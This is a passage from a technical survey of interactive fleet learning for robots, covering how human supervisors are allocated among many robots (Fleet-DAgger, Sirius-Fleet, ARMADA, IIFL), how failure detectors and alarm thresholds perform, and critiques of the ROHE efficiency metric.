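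Later work has found faults in the uncertainty scores. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, compared ensemble variance with a person's decisions in a driving simulator. The variance gave no warning when the car in front suddenly turned right, though the person saw a need to intervene. It also exceeded the threshold on a curve that the policy had mastered. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, likewise found on real robot arms that ThriftyDAgger often requested help during attempts that were going well. Their method tracks a general-purpose model's estimate of task progress and calls a person when progress drops or stalls. It reacts only after something has started to go wrong, whereas the fleet system in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) requests help when it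 predicts a failure.

### C.U.R. and the methods it competed with

The Berkeley team's own algorithm is C.U.R., which stands for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It assigns supervisors first to robots that have violated a constraint, since these make no progress until someone resets them. It then prioritizes robots whose ensemble variance exceeds a threshold, because human actions there cover situations missing from the data. Robots whose estimated probability of failure exceeds 0.5 come last, since steering them now may prevent a reset later.

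The order is different at the start of a run. For the first 250, 1,000 or 2,500 of the 10,000 steps, depending on the task, robots that have violated a constraint score zero and are not reset. An early policy fails so often that supervisors would otherwise do little but reset robots, which teaches the policy nothing. Leaving the failed robots alone lets the supervisors steer the active ones. In the example above, robot 4 would have scored zero during this period, so Ben would have gone to robot 3 and the dataset would have gained a pair.

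*Fleet-DAgger* compares C.U.R. with four other methods:

- Constraint gives hard resets only, so the policy never learns from corrections. To compensate, the team gave it extra demonstrations equal in amount to the average human time that C.U.R. used.
- Random gives each robot a random score at each step, with a threshold set so that its expected human time matches that of C.U.R.
- Fleet-EnsembleDAgger puts uncertain robots first and fallen ones second.
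- Fleet-ThriftyDAgger does the same, but with a weighted sum of uncertainty and the goal critic's risk in place of uncertainty alone.

The team doesn't describe any matching of human time for the last two, so their results are harder to compare with those of C.U.R.

### A hundred simulated robots

The experiments ran on the IFL Benchmark, the team's open-source toolkit, which simulates the whole fleet on one graphics processor. Users can replace the learning robot, the supervisor or the allocation rule separately. The benchmark has three tasks. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot must walk without falling. In Anymal, a four-legged robot must walk without landing on its torso or knees. In AllegroHand, a four-fingered hand must turn a cube to a target position without dropping it.

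Each run had 100 robots, ten supervisors and 10,000 time steps, and the team averaged three runs per method. Both t_R and t_T were five steps. The supervisors were programs that had mastered the tasks through reinforcement learning. The robots' initial policy was trained on 5,000 state-action pairs from demonstrations.

On all three tasks, C.U.R. had more successful completions and a higher ROHE than every other method. The largest gap in ROHE was a factor of 8.8, across all tasks and competitors, one of which never learns from corrections. On AllegroHand, the margin in ROHE was smaller, and C.U.R. needed more hard resets than the others. The team suspect that on a task this hard, putting resets first mainly gives the robots more chances to drop the cube. In further runs, C.U.R. did better than versions of itself without the initial period or without one or two of its three criteria.

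The team then varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. On the two walking tasks, successes increased with more supervisors, but 50 supervisors achieved hardly more than 25 did, and ROHE was highest with ten. A lone supervisor did almost nothing but resets. Each reset takes five steps, so one person can do at most 2,000 in 10,000 steps. With ten supervisors to reset them, 100 humanoids running the demonstration-only policy fell 11,925 times in that period. On AllegroHand, having more than five supervisors made little visible difference.

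Lowering the minimum intervention time t_T from five steps to one reduced ROHE because supervisors left too early. Raising it to 20 or more also reduced ROHE, since a supervisor who keeps control for that long is mostly producing ordinary demonstrations. The simulated supervisors lost no time when they switched robots, but real people do, so a minimum somewhat longer than five steps would probably work better for them.

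### Four real arms

The physical trial was much smaller, with four robot arms in two labs about a kilometre apart. Each arm had to push a small cube to a target on a square board, choosing one of four directions at every step. Two members of the team supervised, steering by keyboard over the internet or moving the cube by hand when it got stuck at the edge. Each method had three runs of 250 steps.

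C.U.R. again did best on successes, resets, idle time and ROHE, though *Fleet-DAgger* reports that the margin was small. One likely reason is that the safety critic had to judge risk from camera images, which is harder than using the exact joint positions available in simulation. The other is that people's varied corrections can raise the uncertainty score. If the cube has to go up and to the right, a person may push it up first or right first. The training data then contain both answers, so the policy appears uncertain and the robot requests help where any reasonable push would do. A simulated supervisor that always gives the same answer in the same state doesn't cause this problem.

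This weakness comes from the learner as much as from the allocation rule. The Berkeley lab's next system replaced the policy with an energy-based one, which can represent several correct actions. *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision* (Shen, 2026) similarly used a diffusion policy on the benchmark's AllegroHand task, with the policy's own training loss as the uncertainty signal. Its success rate was higher than the original network's, but the threshold for requesting help needed recalibrating against actual outcomes to stay within the budget of human time.

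### Random help and the better learner

An appendix to *Fleet-DAgger* contains a result that fits poorly with the main ones. After training, the team ran each learned policy for another 10,000 steps. The ten supervisors reset robots but did not steer them, so this run measures what the robots had learned. The table gives average successes, with hard resets in brackets.

| Training method | Humanoid | Anymal | AllegroHand |
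|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 (11,925) | 33 (1,134) | 70 (523) |
| Random | 746 (340) | 207 (232) | 7,360 (2,954) |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 (570) | 257 (109) | 3,032 (1,765) |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | not run | not run | 4,296 (1,398) |
| C.U.R. | 771 (289) | 257 (64) | 6,033 (2,344) |
| Supervisor program controls every robot | 894 (115) | 293 (1) | 21,609 (1,202) |

The biggest difference is between demonstrations and corrections of any kind. The demonstration-only policy received extra data equal to C.U.R.'s human time, but its humanoids never completed a walk. With random corrections, they had 746 successes. This is strong evidence for DAgger's basic idea that data should come from states the learner reaches, and it suggests that the choice among those states matters less.

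On Humanoid, C.U.R. and Random are too close to separate with three runs each. On Anymal, C.U.R. has a moderate lead. On AllegroHand, the policy trained with Random had 22% more successes without human help than the one trained with C.U.R., for the same expected human time. The gap of 1,327 successes is more than five times the variation between runs of either method. Throughout training, however, while people were still helping, the fleet had got more done on this task with C.U.R.

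The team's explanation is that 10,000 steps are too few to learn such a hard task. That explains why both policies fall short of the supervisor's 21,609 successes, but not why Random did better than C.U.R. in the same time. Resets may be a more direct reason. C.U.R. gives them first priority after its initial period, and they can take up much of the human time on a task where robots keep dropping the cube. Each reset puts a robot hand back to work but adds nothing to the dataset, so two allocation rules can use the same amount of human time and collect different amounts of training data.

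Redundancy may also play a part. If ten robots are uncertain because they all hold the cube in the same awkward way, C.U.R. can send a supervisor to each and get ten nearly identical corrections. Random picks cover the states the policy visits more evenly, and DAgger's guarantee is about average error over those states. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) addresses redundancy directly. Its method, ASA, assumes diminishing returns, so a correction adds less value to a set that already contains a similar one. In simulations with 100 robots, ASA's ROHE was up to 3.37 times that of earlier methods.

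Nobody has tested these explanations separately on the AllegroHand result, and one task is not enough to show that random allocation is generally better for learning. The result does show that a fleet can learn more from correcting a robot other than the one in most trouble. An operator who cares about today's output should probably reset the fallen hand. If the fleet will run for years, it may be better to leave that hand idle and correct a robot that is still working, but poorly.

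### Testing the measure

ROHE is meant to resolve this trade-off, since a better policy earns more reward later and so raises the numerator. But it includes only reward earned before the run ends at step T, so a short run favours rules that produce immediate successes. A longer run could reverse the ranking of the rules.

Even for runs after training, ROHE may not favour the fleet with the most successes. *Fleet-DAgger* reports no ROHE for the runs in the table above because nobody steered the robots, but the formula also counts resets as human time. At five steps per reset, AllegroHand's ROHE is about 5.0 for Random, 5.1 for C.U.R. and 6.1 for Fleet-ThriftyDAgger, the reverse of their order by successes. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger ranks first despite having the fewest successes (4,296) because its robots dropped the cube less than half as often as those trained with Random. Whether it should rank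 first depends on how much a success is worth compared with a minute of someone's time, and ROHE has no parameter for that.

The ratio is also unreliable when human time is low. A fleet with 50 successes and only 100 time steps of help has a ROHE of 0.1 × 50/(1 + 1) = 2.5, six times that of the fleet with 800 successes. The team saw this on AllegroHand, where a version that used only uncertainty had a very high early ROHE although it completed few tasks. The 1 in the denominator reduces this effect by an amount that depends on the unit of human time. If human time is measured in single steps instead of hundreds, the ROHE of the fleet with 50 successes is twelve times that of the other fleet.

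The factor M/N also means that adding idle supervisors raises ROHE. If the company in the worked example puts ten more people on standby and they never touch a robot, M doubles and ROHE rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The formula doesn't count the time people spend waiting, though an employer pays them as much for it as for working. This also makes the reported peak at ten supervisors hard to interpret. Larger teams achieved at least as many successes, so under the formula, a team of 50 can have a lower ROHE than a team of ten only if its average member was busier.

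ROHE also counts every step of human work equally, whether the supervisor is steering by keyboard or walking over to a fallen machine, and it adds nothing for switching between robots. Suppose the 20,000 steps of help in the worked example came in 4,000 interventions of five steps, and the supervisor needed ten more steps each time to get their bearings. The true human time would then be 60,000 steps, and ROHE would drop from 0.40 to 0.13. With interventions of 20 steps, it would drop only to 0.27. A fall that breaks the robot counts no more than one that leaves it unharmed, because failures affect ROHE only through lost reward and reset time.

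Other researchers use the name ROHE for a different formula, so their values can't be compared with those in *Fleet-DAgger*. Li and colleagues divide the success rate of robot and person together by 1 + H/T, where H/T is the share of episodes in which the person steps in. This version can't exceed 1, and it equals 0.5 if a person steps in during every episode and every episode succeeds. Li and colleagues sensibly also report how often the policy succeeds alone. In their block-stacking task, that rate rose from 65% to 80% over two rounds of corrections while ROHE fell from 0.667 to 0.643.

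### What the model assumes

The Berkeley team list six assumptions behind the formulation. Each makes the problem easier than the one a company faces.

| Assumption | Consequence |
|---|---|
| All supervisors follow the same policy | The rule chooses which robot gets help but has no reason to prefer one person to another, and no way to handle disagreements or mistakes |
| All robots have the same states and actions | A warehouse that mixes arms and carts falls outside the model |
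| Robots don't affect one another | The model misses traffic jams like the one in San Francisco, where freeing one car lets others move |
| Supervisors understand every scene at once and switch instantly | Short interventions look cheaper than they are |
| Every hard reset takes the same time | The rule can't put off a slow repair and do three quick ones first |
| Robots act in step, with no network delay | A supervisor never loses the connection halfway through a correction |

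ASA relaxes the last of these by accounting for unreliable connections when it assigns people. Akcin and colleagues tested it under several network conditions, including a real 5G connection. The UT Austin Swarm Lab (2024), where they developed the method, reports that its advantage was greatest where connections were unstable.

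## Sirius-Fleet: asking for help when failure is predicted

Fleet-DAgger's allocation rules work only as well as the software judges which robots are in trouble. Sirius-Fleet, a 2024 system from the University of Texas at Austin, focuses on that judgement. It predicts what a robot's behaviour will lead to and alerts a person if the prediction resembles a failure or an unfamiliar situation. The system builds on Sirius, in which one person watched one robot.

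### What Sirius learns from a takeover

Control in Sirius is human-gated, meaning a person decides when to take over from the robot. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) uses both the person's actions, which show how to get out of a difficult state, and the moment of the takeover, which suggests that the robot's last few actions were bad.

Their software labels every recorded step as a demonstration, an intervention, a pre-intervention or an ordinary robot action. Pre-interventions are the 15 robot actions before each takeover, which span about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. Training then minimises −w log π(a|s), where the weight w is a class's intended share of the training signal divided by its actual share of the data. The intended share is half for interventions and zero for pre-interventions. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and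 robot actions fill the rest. For an invented dataset of 10,000 steps, the weights are as follows.

| Class | Steps | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot action | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Intervention | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-intervention | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |

Here one step of human correction counts about eleven times as much as one ordinary robot step.

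Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of deployment and retraining on two simulated and two real tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Their policies' success rates beat those of the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. The real-hardware results come from one training run per method and 32 trials each. In simulation, the policy got worse when they removed the special weight of any class, or when they set the target share for interventions well above or below half.

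They also tested what to delete when storage fills up, which would happen sooner with a fleet than with a single robot. When storage was capped at 500 attempts, deleting the attempts with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast.

Each task had only one operator, who had to watch constantly. The 15-step window also fits that operator's reaction time. With a slower supervisor, some of the robot's mistakes would fall outside the window and be classed as ordinary. If robots have to queue for help, the wait lengthens the gap between a mistake and the takeover, so a fixed window may miss the mistake altogether.

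### From forecast to alarm

Sirius-Fleet relieves the person of constant watching:

1. Before deployment, the team trains a visual world model on varied robot data. This network compresses recent camera images into a latent state, a compact list of numbers, and predicts the latent states that will follow.
2. While a robot works, the world model forecasts the outcome of its planned actions.
3. Two anomaly predictors take the forecast as input. One estimates whether it resembles a failure, the other whether it lies outside familiar territory.
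4. If a predictor raises an alarm, the system alerts a person, who watches the robot and takes over if necessary.
5. The new data retrain the shared policy and the predictors for the next round.

Forecasting failures matters because people don't respond instantly. If a supervisor needs two seconds to react, help arrives at least two seconds after an alarm about the robot's present state, and later if the supervisor is busy with another robot.

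The failure predictor needs examples of trouble, and takeovers are a natural source because they happen when a person judges that something is going wrong. Software can recognise unfamiliar states by grouping familiar ones into clusters and measuring how far a new state lies from the nearest cluster. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) object in *ARMADA* that such methods need failure data collected in advance, which scales poorly on real robots.

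As the policy improves, the predictors adjust their criteria, so the robots request help less often. This adjustment could go wrong if a lack of takeovers counts as evidence that the robot was doing fine. Alarms that a supervisor was too busy to answer would then be treated as false alarms, and the predictors would learn not to raise them.

The team tested Sirius-Fleet in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, and on real tasks from the Mutex benchmark, and reported gains in both policy performance and monitoring accuracy. These benchmarks show whether one policy and its predictors can cover many tasks, but not whether one person can serve many robots, which depends heavily on how many alarms the robots raise.

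### Fifty robots and their alarms

A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. Several recent detectors for VLAs choose the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a set of successful attempts. *Foresight* (2026) first computes the average μₜ of those attempts' scores at each time step t, and a measure σₜ of how much they vary. For each attempt, it then finds the largest value of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ over time, where sₜ is the attempt's score. It sets the threshold at μₜ + qσₜ, choosing q so that a share α of the attempts would have crossed the threshold at some point. If α is 5% and there are 200 attempts, about 190 stay below the threshold throughout.

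*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that the guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm during a new successful attempt to α. It holds only if the new attempt is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that they all come from the same conditions. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour all undermine this condition. In a fleet that learns, every retraining of the policy also undermines it. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed attempts.

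The false-alarm rate can end up far from its target. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tuned detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data and then measured them on other attempts. A simple detector that measures how long the robot's hand has been nearly still gave false alarms in 7.25% of successful attempts by the VLA OpenVLA-OFT. A detector that uses the VLA's internal activations averaged 26.5% on tasks it was not trained on.

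Suppose 50 robots each make 12 attempts an hour, and 14% of attempts fail, as with OpenVLA-OFT in this experiment. The detector catches 88% of failures, as the simple one did. A supervisor needs 20 seconds to check an alarm, and another 60 to correct the robot if it is failing. The last row is for the same detector with a better policy.

| Attempts that fail | False-alarm rate | Real alarms per hour | Missed failures | False alarms | Supervisor minutes per hour |
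|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5% | 74 | 10 | 26 | 107 |
| 14% | 7.25% | 74 | 10 | 37 | 111 |
| 14% | 26.5% | 74 | 10 | 137 | 144 |
| 2% | 7.25% | 11 | 1 | 43 | 28 |

The fleet needs about two supervisors at first, mostly for real failures, so a few extra false alarms hardly matter. After the policy has improved, half a supervisor is enough, but four out of five alarms are false, and these false alarms take up half of the working time. A threshold that was sensible in the first month is therefore too sensitive later, which is a good reason to adjust it over time, as Sirius-Fleet does.

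False alarms take up operators' time, and they can also worsen operators' performance and reduce their trust in automation. In the research summarised in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), false alarms often did more of this damage than misses, though not in every study. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes a possible remedy, in which software learns from the alarms an operator dismisses and suppresses similar ones. But a tired operator also dismisses real alarms, and the software could learn to suppress those too.

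### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

In the example, a false alarm costs a 20-second look. It costs far more if the alarm automatically stops the robot and restarts the task, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rate at which this stops being worthwhile:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) / K

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and c is the cost of one time step. T is the length of a failed attempt, and t is the time of the alarm. K is the cost of a false alarm, which is the cost of the reset and the replacement attempt minus the cost of the time saved by stopping the first attempt early. One reset has a cost of 1, and a typical successful attempt has a cost of 0.1.

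For the simple detector on OpenVLA-OFT, failed attempts lasted 220 steps and the alarm came at step 133 on average. Stopping a failure saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, whereas a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore cancelled out the benefit of about fourteen caught failures. The detector would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

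On the two main sets of tests, none of the detectors demonstrably did better than never intervening. A timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 came closer to matching never intervening than the simple detector did. In tests with deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often, a detector based on internal activations saved resources in three of six evaluations. All these failures were simulated timeouts, where the only loss is time. If a failure can break a glass or a gripper, a much higher false-alarm rate may be worth tolerating.

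The alarms also came late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulator to saved points in 66 failed attempts and ran the robot several times from each point. Only 14 attempts had a point from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it simply continued. That number rose to 33 when a script first made the arm pause, let go of what it held and back away, and the last such point typically came at step 64. A human supervisor can do more than this script and might be able to rescue an attempt after that point, but the study involved no people.

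Published accuracy scores can hide such lateness. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In these benchmarks, successful attempts end early while failed ones run until time is up, so a detector that only counts steps can reach an AUROC of 1.000. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compares four detectors with and without this advantage. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.836 to 1.000 over whole attempts, but from 0.444 to 0.629 when they saw only the first five planning steps, which every attempt reaches.

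Earlier warnings have drawbacks too. In *ReAP* (2026), the detectors that warned earlier than the paper's own method on the VLA π0 also produced substantially more false alarms. On OpenVLA, the detector with the longest average lead time caught relatively few failures. The failure start times are approximate because another AI model estimated them from video frames.

### When the expert changes

These thresholds come from past data. ConformalDAgger, which Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, instead draws an interval around each action the robot intends to take and keeps adjusting the intervals during deployment by comparing the intended actions with what the person does. The robot requests help when the interval becomes too wide.

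Whenever the person acts, the software updates the half-width q of the interval:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α)

The error errₜ is 1 if the person's action falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside. The step size is γ, and pₜ is the probability of getting feedback at time t. If the half-width is 5 cm, γ = 1 cm and α = 10%, then with constant feedback (p = 1) an action outside the interval increases the half-width to 5.9 cm, and one inside reduces it to 4.9 cm. Nine actions inside offset one outside, so the interval settles where about one action in ten falls outside it. If feedback comes only a fifth of the time, each update is five times as large to compensate.

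Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches α regardless of the order of the data. This guarantee is stronger than the one for fixed thresholds because it doesn't require conditions to stay the same. However, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

In a simulated test, an expert program taught a robot to carry a cup to one place and later switched to another. With ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of control time rose at once from about 20% to about 60%, while with EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%. The policy retrained with ConformalDAgger also adapted faster. An ensemble has difficulty detecting such a change because its networks all learned the old goal, so their predictions still agree. ConformalDAgger had little or no advantage when the expert didn't change or when only the robot's starting position changed. On a real arm that wiped a whiteboard,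 it also requested more help when the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, and then learned a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger.

The method depends on feedback that the robot didn't request. If the interval is narrow and nobody steps in, the software can't detect that the expert now wants something else. In the main experiments, unrequested feedback came 20% of the time, which would keep ten people busy in a fleet of 50. A fleet would have to work with much less of this feedback, so changes would be detected later.

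Several supervisors would create a different problem. If Ana wipes in straight lines and Ben in zigzags, every change of shift looks like a change of expert, so the interval widens and the robots request more help even though neither person has made a mistake.

### ARMADA: three robots and a queue

Yu and colleagues tested failure detection with several real robots running at once. Their detector, FLOAT, compares the robot's attempt so far with each human demonstration. It represents each moment by the policy's internal encoding of the camera images, then uses optimal transport to match moments in the two recordings so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. The failure score is this total for the closest demonstration. Because FLOAT compares whole stretches of behaviour, a brief deviation raises the score less than a lasting one.

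If the score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores from successful attempts, the robot joins a queue, and the next free person helps the robot that has waited longest. This policy is simpler than C.U.R. because it does not depend on how urgent the problem is or how much the fleet could learn from it.

The threshold is meant to adapt to mistakes, but the published rule appears to have its signs reversed. As written, the rule would raise the threshold after a missed failure, making another miss more likely. In the detection tests, the team calibrated the threshold on 30 attempts and kept it fixed for the next 30, so those results don't depend on the rule.

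Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT's accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four tasks. Their detailed results give 94.5% for pouring marbles but 80.2% for hanging a mug on a holder. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 93.7%, so the results for individual tasks are a better guide. On the mug task, FLOAT missed 22% of failures and gave false alarms in 18% of successful attempts. Some of these false alarms came when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug. At the 18% rate, the fleet of 50 in the first three rows of the table would have about 90 false alarms an hour.

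When FLOAT raises an alarm, the robot can also rewind to the latest moment at which its score was at most a fifth of the current one, while a person puts the objects back. The correction then starts from a state the policy can plausibly reach, instead of from a mug lying on its side. Over three rounds, the success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The share of human intervention started higher because of the rewinding, but fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Without rewinding, the policy improved noticeably less, so better detection doesn't account for all of the gains over Sirius.

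In the fleet test, three robots folded towels at the same time, each among different distracting objects. The team ran three cycles, each with 20 minutes of folding followed by retraining the policy. The robots produced more than twice as much correction data as a single robot did in the same time, and the resulting policy did better in a fourth, unseen setting. Part of that advantage may come from the variety of the three scenes, since the single robot worked in only one.

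Three robots are far fewer than 50, and FLOAT reacts to departures after they begin instead of predicting them. After an alarm, someone also has to gather up the spilled marbles before the robot can try again, which a remote supervisor can't do.

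## IIFL: supervisors who do the task in different correct ways

Fleet-DAgger assumes that every supervisor steers the same way. *IIFL* (implicit interactive fleet learning; Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. It allows for supervisors who each follow their own policy and may even act differently in the same situation on different occasions. IIFL keeps Fleet-DAgger's allocation algorithm, which prioritizes uncertain robots first and failed ones second, but replaces the policy network and the uncertainty score because both go wrong when people solve a task in different correct ways.

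### Why averaging fails at a fork

Datta and colleagues' simplest test is a simulated maze in which the path forks around a rectangular obstacle and then continues along a corridor. A program gives 100 demonstrations, passing above the obstacle in about half of them and below it in the rest. The learner gets the same kind of data as it would from a team in which half the supervisors always go above and half always go below.

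Suppose each action is a pair of numbers, one for forward and one for sideways movement. At the fork, half the actions in the data are (0.7, 0.7) and the other half are (0.7, −0.7). The mean, (0.7, 0), leads straight into the obstacle, but its average squared error is 0.49. A policy that always goes above the obstacle matches only half the data, so its average squared error is 0.98, twice as high. Training to minimize squared error therefore favors the action that leads into the obstacle. In the maze itself, the two directions averaged out to no movement, and the robot never got past the fork in 100 trials.

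Networks that can commit to one side solve this problem, but they may commit to different sides, which raises the ensemble variance that Fleet-DAgger uses to measure uncertainty. If three of five such networks output 0.7 for the sideways movement and two output −0.7, the variance is 0.47, about twice the 0.24 in the earlier example of an unfamiliar state. Every robot that reached this familiar fork would then call for help. With ordinary networks, the variance can instead be too low, because they may all output the same average, which would drive the robot into the obstacle.

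### An energy for every action

An ordinary policy network takes a state and outputs an action. IIFL's network takes a state s and a candidate action a, and outputs one number, the energy E(s, a). A low energy means that the action fits what supervisors did in such states. The energies define a probability for every action:

π(a|s) = e^(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

The normalising constant Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of e^(−E(s, a)) over all possible actions, or the integral if the actions are continuous. At the fork, "above" and "below" can both have low energy while "straight ahead" has high energy.

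The training method comes from implicit behavioural cloning, an earlier technique by Florence and colleagues that learns from demonstrations only. For each recorded pair (s, a), the program generates some other actions ãⱼ as counter-examples (eight in IIFL) and minimises

−log [ e^(−E(s, a)) / (e^(−E(s, a)) + Σⱼ e^(−E(s, ãⱼ))) ].

This is the loss from *Scaled Autonomy* with actions in place of robots and negative energies in place of scores. The counter-examples replace Z(s), which would require a sum over every possible action. Suppose the recorded action is "above", with an energy of 1, and the counter-examples are "straight ahead" with 0 and "backwards" with 2. The fraction is 0.37/(0.37 + 1 + 0.14), or 0.24, and the loss is 1.41. The update lowers the energy of "above" and raises the other two, mostly that of "straight ahead". "Below" can also be a counter-example, but the other half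 of the recordings lower its energy again. No recording lowers the energy of "straight ahead", because nobody chose it.

Since the network doesn't output an action, the software has to search for one. It uses Langevin sampling, which starts from random actions and repeatedly moves them a small step towards lower energy while adding random noise. The random start and noise let the search end on either side of the obstacle. IIFL takes 100 steps, which get smaller as the search goes on.

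With the energy model and no corrections, the robot got past the fork in the maze but failed all 100 trials. Datta and colleagues had added wind to the corridor that was absent from the demonstrations. The wind pushed the robot to the top edge, and the robot had no examples of how to get back. After corrections during interactive training taught it to handle the wind, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials without help, though it still needed the energy model to get past the fork.

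### Comparing two models without their constants

To measure uncertainty, IIFL trains two energy models on different random samples of the data. It then compares their whole probability distributions, π₁ and π₂, instead of single actions drawn from them.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of this difference. It is the average of log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s) over actions drawn from π₁. Its value generally changes if the two models swap roles, although neither is more correct than the other. The Jeffreys divergence D removes this asymmetry by adding the KL divergences in both directions.

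Write ⟨…⟩₁ for an average over actions drawn from π₁, and ⟨…⟩₂ for one over actions drawn from π₂. By the definition of the energy model, log πᵢ = −Eᵢ − log Zᵢ. Substituting this gives

KL(π₁, π₂) = ⟨E₂ − E₁⟩₁ − log Z₁ + log Z₂

KL(π₂, π₁) = ⟨E₁ − E₂⟩₂ − log Z₂ + log Z₁.

In the sum, the normalising constants cancel:

D = ⟨E₂ − E₁⟩₁ + ⟨E₁ − E₂⟩₂.

The software can therefore draw some actions from each model, calculate their energies in both and take the averages. For a fleet of 100 simulated robots, this took about one second per time step, compared with about seven seconds when estimating the constants directly.

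In an example state with only two possible actions, "above" and "below", model 1 assigns them energies of 0 and 2, and model 2 assigns them 2 and 0. Model 1 gives "above" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 and "below" 0.119, and model 2 does the reverse. The first average is 0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × (−2), or about 1.523. The second is the same by symmetry, so D, their sum, is about 3.05.

Adding 10 to both of model 1's energies makes them (10, 12) but doesn't change its probabilities. The first average falls by 10 to −8.477, the second rises by 10 to 11.523, and D is still 3.05. It matters that D stays the same because the training loss depends only on differences between energies in the same state, so two networks can give every action the same probability and still have energies at quite different levels.

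At a familiar fork, both models assign about the same energy to "above" and "below", so D is close to zero however much the sampled actions differ. Even if one model happened to split 60:40 between the routes and the other 40:60, D would be only 0.16.

However, D is also zero when both models give every action the same energy, which means they can't tell good actions from bad ones in that state. Datta and colleagues expect the models' different starting weights and training samples to make them disagree in unfamiliar states. They checked this on 1,000 states by comparing D with the distance between the robot's action and the expert's. The correlation was 0.69 with two models and 0.80 with five, which took 2.6 times the computation. The robot in this test had a unimodal policy, so the result supports D as a measure of the robot's uncertainty but does not test it in states with several correct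 actions.

### Four ways to grasp a cube

The table gives results averaged over three runs for the two experiments in which supervisors had different habits. "Ordinary" means a network that outputs one action.

| Method | Cube stacking: successes | Block pushing: successes | Block pushing: hard resets | Block pushing: ROHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, nobody steers | 0.3 | 2.0 | 51.0 | – |
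| Energy model, nobody steers | 0.0 | 20.3 | 35.3 | – |
| Ordinary network, people steer | 7.0 | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| Energy model, random allocation | 0.0 | not run | not run | not run |
| IIFL | 26.7 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

In the cube-stacking simulation, ten scripted supervisors oversaw 100 robot arms for 10,000 time steps. Each arm had to place one cube on another. The supervisors were in four groups, and each group turned the gripper to a different angle before grasping. IIFL had almost four times as many successes as the ordinary network that received the same kind of help.

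However, the robots learned nothing from these interventions, because supervisors who could teach interactively were hard to script and the policy was therefore frozen. Any benefit from representing several styles must have come from the ten demonstrations that trained the initial policy. Random allocation also did much worse than it had in Fleet-DAgger's AllegroHand test because, without learning, an intervention was useful only if the robot needed help at that moment.

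On cube stacking, IIFL had a ROHE of 7.84 and the ordinary network had 2.30. These values add little to the reward results, because Datta and colleagues set the threshold for requesting help to zero. That kept all ten supervisors busy throughout, so ROHE was the reward divided by a constant.

The energy model may also have learned better for reasons unrelated to disagreement. In three other simulated tasks, all supervisors followed the same policy, and IIFL still matched or beat the ordinary network on nearly every measure. In a version of cube stacking with only two grasping styles, IIFL had 17.7 successes and the ordinary network 9.3, so its advantage was about twofold, compared with almost fourfold with four styles. We would expect this pattern if disagreement caused the advantage, but the two-style result is weak evidence because the standard deviations over three runs were 11.1 and 4.7.

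### Two people pushing in opposite directions

Only the physical trial tested whether a fleet can learn from corrections by supervisors with different habits. Four robot arms each pushed a small cube to a goal on the far side of a square obstacle. Two members of the team supervised by clicking on a camera image to show where the cube should go. When the two routes around the obstacle were equally long, one supervisor always sent the cube clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Otherwise, both chose the shorter route. Each run lasted 150 time steps, and IIFL retrained its policy after steps 50 and 100.

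IIFL had 36.3 successes on average and the ordinary network 7.0, with a ROHE of 0.71 against 0.13. (The paper's abstract describes this as "4.5× higher" because it counts only the increase. The ratio is about 5.5.)

Much of the gap existed before any corrections, since the energy model had 20.3 successes after training on demonstrations alone. People helped bring about some of the further 16 successes by steering, and Datta and colleagues do not report how the final policy did without help. The trial therefore shows that conflicting corrections did not spoil the policy, but not how much the policy learned from them.

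Resets also affected the comparison. Each took five steps, so they used about 60% of the two people's time with IIFL and about 80% with the ordinary network. The ordinary network, which was the worse policy, therefore also got fewer corrections.

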